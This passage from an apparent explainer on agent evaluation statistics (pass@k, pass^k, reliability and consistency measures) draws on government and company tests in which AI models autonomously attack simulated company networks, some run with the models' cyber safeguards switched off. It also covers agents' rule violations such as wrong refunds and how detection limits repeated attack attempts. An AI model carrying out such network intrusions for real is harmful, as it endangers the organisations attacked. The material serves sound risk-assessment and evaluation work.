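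If one model's curve is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k and pass^k are also at least as high at every k. If the curves cross, there is a trade-off that the average can hide. Dragoi and colleagues tested trained models on unfamiliar problems. Two of them, one trained with GRPO and the other with its variant GSPO, had almost the same pass@1 (17.9% and 18.0%). The GRPO model had a success rate of at least 20% on more problems (22.7% against 20.3%), while the GSPO model had a success rate of at least 80% on more (15.4% against 12.0%).

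A curve drawn from few runs should be read with the same caution as the plug-in estimator. If every task has a p of 0.8 and the evaluator runs each one five times, about a third of the tasks will succeed every time and about a quarter will have an observed success rate below 80%. The estimated curve then slopes gradually, while the true curve has a single drop at 0.8. The area under the estimated curve is still right on average, because it equals the estimate of pass@1, which chance variation does not bias.

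## What the distribution means for judging usefulness and risk

Whether a success rate is high enough depends on what someone wants from the system. A programmer with good tests can run an agent ten times on the same bug and keep whichever patch passes, so the chance of at least one success matters. A shop whose agent handles the same refund request ten times a day needs every attempt to succeed, which has probability p^10 if each attempt succeeds with probability p. If only one attempt is possible, as with an irreversible payment, only the task's own p matters. Pass@1 may be a poor estimate of that p, because the task may be much easier or harder than the benchmark's average.

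Some people can also choose the task. A manager can give an agent only the kinds of invoice it always gets right, and an attacker can look for the kind of network that a model breaks into most often. Both depend on the tasks with the highest p, which can't be identified from a benchmark average.

### Two systems with a pass@1 of 5%

Suppose an "even" system has a 5% chance of solving each task on any attempt, while a "specialist" system always solves the same 5% of tasks and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 5%.

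| What the user needs | Even system | Specialist system |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one attempt at a random task | 5% | 5% |
| At least one success in 20 attempts at a random task (pass@20) | 64% | 5% |
| 20 successes in 20 attempts at a random task (pass^20) | practically 0 | 5% |
| At least one success in single attempts at 20 random tasks | 64% | 64% |
| Success in one attempt at the task with the highest p | 5% | 100% |
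| 20 successes in 20 attempts at the task with the highest p | practically 0 | 100% |

The pooled formula gives both systems a pass@20 of 64% and a pass^20 of about 10^(−26). For the specialist, it overstates pass@20 by 59 percentage points, because the 19 retries add nothing. Its near-zero pass^20 also fails to reflect the tasks that the specialist solves reliably.

The pooled formula is right for the fourth row, where every attempt goes to a different task drawn at random from a large pool. On a fixed list of tasks, differences in p help someone who tries each task once and needs only one success. If the system always solves one of 20 tasks and never solves the others, the average p is 0.05 and trying all 20 is certain to produce a success. If every task has a p of 0.05, the chance of at least one success is 64%. So at a given average, uneven success rates help a user who can move on to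 other tasks, although they hurt a user who keeps retrying one random task.

With either system, a user has to try 20 random tasks on average to get the first success. The specialist will then solve that task every time, whereas the even system needs another 20 attempts on average for each further success.

An evaluator can tell the two systems apart with a few extra runs. Both succeed on about five of 100 tasks when each task is run once. If the evaluator then reruns the successful tasks once, the specialist solves all of them again. If there are five such tasks, the even system has about a three in ten million chance of doing the same.

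Rerunning the tasks with the best results is worthwhile when looking for reliable abilities, because the highest observed success rate tends to exceed the highest p. If an agent has a p of 0.5 on each of 100 tasks and attempts each task five times, it will succeed in all five runs on about three tasks by luck.

### Ten attempts at a simulated network attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built a simulated company network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10, as AISI reported in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

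Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of p. The exact 95% interval is 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. For the first interval, if p were below 7%, three or more successes would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and if p were above 65%, three or fewer would also occur less than 2.5% of the time. If both versions had the same p, their nine successes would be split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time.

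The evidence for a real improvement is stronger when other results are considered alongside these two counts. The newer version also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had not completed it.

The uncertainty also affects any forecast of repeated use. For the earlier version, the interval for p puts the chance of at least one success in three attempts between 19% and 96%, and the chance of three successes in a row between almost zero and 28%. An evaluator who reported only whether each version had succeeded at least once in ten attempts would give both the same score, although one had twice as many successes.

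These intervals assume independent attempts, and they apply only to this network and set-up. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens and expects that a larger budget would improve the results. More attempts would narrow the interval for this one p, but they would not show how the model does on other networks. AISI's other results for Mythos Preview vary widely. It solved all six of the longest tasks in a separate set of narrower ones every time, and its average on expert-level tasks was 73%. Because AISI has only a few simulated networks, it treats comparisons based on them as weaker evidence than those based on its larger set of narrow tasks, as it explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

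By December 2026, newer models had succeeded in every completed run on a harder network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulation with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. There were too few runs to show that the newer models would always succeed, since the 95% intervals for their success rates start at 74% for 12 out of 12 and 72% for 11 out of 11.

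The set-up also made success easier than it would be elsewhere. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a configuration error gave them more initial access than intended. The network had automated protection but no security team to respond, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. That judgement concerns how p varies across networks, which matters more than the result on an average network to an attacker who can choose among them.

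### What evaluators publish

AISI gives success counts for its simulated networks but mostly averages for its narrower tasks. For instance, its July comparison of open and closed models reports average success over five attempts at each of 70 tasks. AISI must have counts for each task, because it compares the models' costs on tasks that both solved every time, but it does not list those counts. Readers therefore cannot calculate pass@5 or pass^5.

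AISI also reports an 80% time horizon, an estimate of how long a task can be, in human expert time, before a model's chance of success falls below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 16 minutes. Because the 80% is an average across tasks, the figure does not show how reliably the model completes any one task or how much a retry would help.

The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded in 59% of attempts on average across ten long attack scenarios, and at least once on nine of them. These figures don't show how many scenarios the model solved on every attempt, which someone worried about a dependable attack would want to know. If every scenario counts equally towards the average, the number could be anywhere from zero to five.

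Irregular reports average success rates for three skill areas on a set of 22 shorter challenges. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt in two of the areas and in 52% of attempts in the third, evasion. A single average over the whole set would have hidden which abilities are reliable.

### Is pass@k misleading for agents?

In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker, an engineer who works on AI agents at Amazon Web Services, argues that pass@k is "exponentially forgiving". Brooker gives the example of a 20-sided die on which only one face counts as a success. The die fails on 95% of rolls, but its pass@100 is 99.4%. Brooker adds that a fairly small k is usually enough to make anything look good.

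The die behaves like the even system, with the same p on every attempt. But agents usually have some tasks with a p at or near 0, and these can keep pass@k low even when k is large. The specialist system's pass@k stays at 5% however large k is. A high pass@k is therefore informative, because it shows that impossible tasks aren't a large share of the total.

Brooker's practical complaint is harder to answer. A person who has to check every result will see an average of (1 − p)/p failures before the first success. If p is 0.05, that is 19 failures, and few people would keep using such an agent, whatever its pass@20.

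Brooker prefers pass^k for work with several steps, because users are satisfied only when every step succeeds. But pass^k measures repeated success on the same task, and the steps of a job usually differ in difficulty. Suppose a job has one step with a p of 0.9 and another with a p of 0.1, and the steps succeed or fail independently. The agent completes the job 9% of the time. A benchmark of those two steps has a pass^2 of 41%, which would be far too high as a prediction of success on the whole job.

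Brooker accepts pass@k for simple tasks that have a reliable way to check the results and no person waiting for them, because with more retries the chance of failure shrinks exponentially while the cost grows only linearly. Some hard tasks also meet the last two conditions, such as writing a program that has thorough tests or a formal proof that software can verify.

The search for security flaws is another such case. A researcher or an attacker can test a copy of a program as often as they like, and a successful break-in is easy to recognise. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. One success can be enough to do harm, because an attacker can reuse a flaw until someone fixes it. Money is not much of an obstacle either, since the median successful run on AISI's harder network cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. A risk assessment that left out pass@k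 would miss what an attacker could achieve through repeated attempts.

### Separate measures of reliability

Accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random, argue Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They propose 12 measures in four groups:

- consistency between repeated runs
- robustness to technical faults and reworded requests
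- predictability, which is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety, which covers how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the consequences are

In the project summarized in Princeton University's *Key Findings*, researchers ran 15 models five times per task on GAIA and on 26 tasks from τ-bench. Accuracy had risen substantially over 24 months of model releases, but reliability had improved only a little. The summary describes the gap between pass@k and pass^k as substantial for all the models.

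Outcome consistency, one of the 12 measures, is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, with each task's observed success rate in place of p. Since (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), the measure equals 1 minus four times the run-to-run variance, or 1 minus twice the gap between pass@k and pass^k at k = 2. Because it uses observed rates, it is too high on average, as is the plug-in estimate of pass^k.

This measure partly depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. An agent with 95% accuracy must score at least 0.81, and an agent that fails every attempt scores a perfect 1. The even system scores 0.81 and the specialist 1, although both fail 95% of the time. This dependence may help explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, that larger models' results vary more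 because they have more ways to approach a task.

Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately from capability. They agree that separate measures would be unnecessary for a model with 100% accuracy, since it would also be reliable, but point out that current models are far from that on realistic tasks. Developers can investigate or block a fixed set of failing tasks, but they cannot do the same when failures occur on different tasks each time.

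They also argue that an agent with 90% accuracy may be a good assistant and still be unacceptable for unattended work. Whether it is better for that 90% to be spread evenly across tasks depends on the use. If p is 0.9 on every task, a person who checks the result and asks for one retry when needed will get a success 99% of the time. If the agent always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the others, the retry adds nothing. The ranking reverses for unattended work that repeats each task 20 times. The agent with p = 0.9 on every task succeeds in all 20 repetitions only 12% of the time, while the other agent does so on 90% of the tasks.

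An agent that consistently fails the same tasks is more useful if someone can tell which results to trust. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. On τ-bench, newer models were generally better at rating their successes above their failures. On GAIA, newer models showed no clear improvement, and some of the newest were worse. Without an outside check, a user could not safely rely on an agent's confidence ratings to decide when to retry.

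### Severity and detection

Pass@k and pass^k count all failures equally, so a badly formatted reply counts as much as a deleted database. In Rabanser and colleagues' analysis of τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. Serious violations were rare, but one could do more harm than many minor ones.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the chance of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from 1. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent with a high-severity violation on 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent with a low-severity violation on 4% of tasks, although a company might accept only the second agent. For this reason, they also report frequency and severity separately, and they leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere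 cannot hide rare disasters.

A failed attempt can also achieve part of its goal. In AISI's April test, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Three of the ten attempts reached the end, so the other seven must have completed about 18 steps on average. In a real attack, the victim might already have suffered serious damage by that point. AISI's later test on the harder network did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, who might continue where a model got stuck.

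Detection changes the value of retries. The 32-step network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts, so a failed attempt did not affect the next one. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a related point from Haigh, who did not regard the December test as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

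Suppose that defenders notice each failed attempt with probability d and then shut the attacker out for good. With no limit on the number of attempts, the chance that the attacker eventually succeeds is

p / [p + d(1 − p)]

An attack with a p of 0.3 has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten unobserved attempts. If defenders notice half of the failures, that chance falls to 46% at most. With a p of 0.05, the chance of at least one success in 20 unobserved attempts is 64%, but the same defenders reduce it to less than 10%. These estimates ignore the possibility that defenders interrupt an attempt that would have succeeded, which would lower the chance further. An attack with a p of 1 never fails, so noticing failures gives no protection against it.
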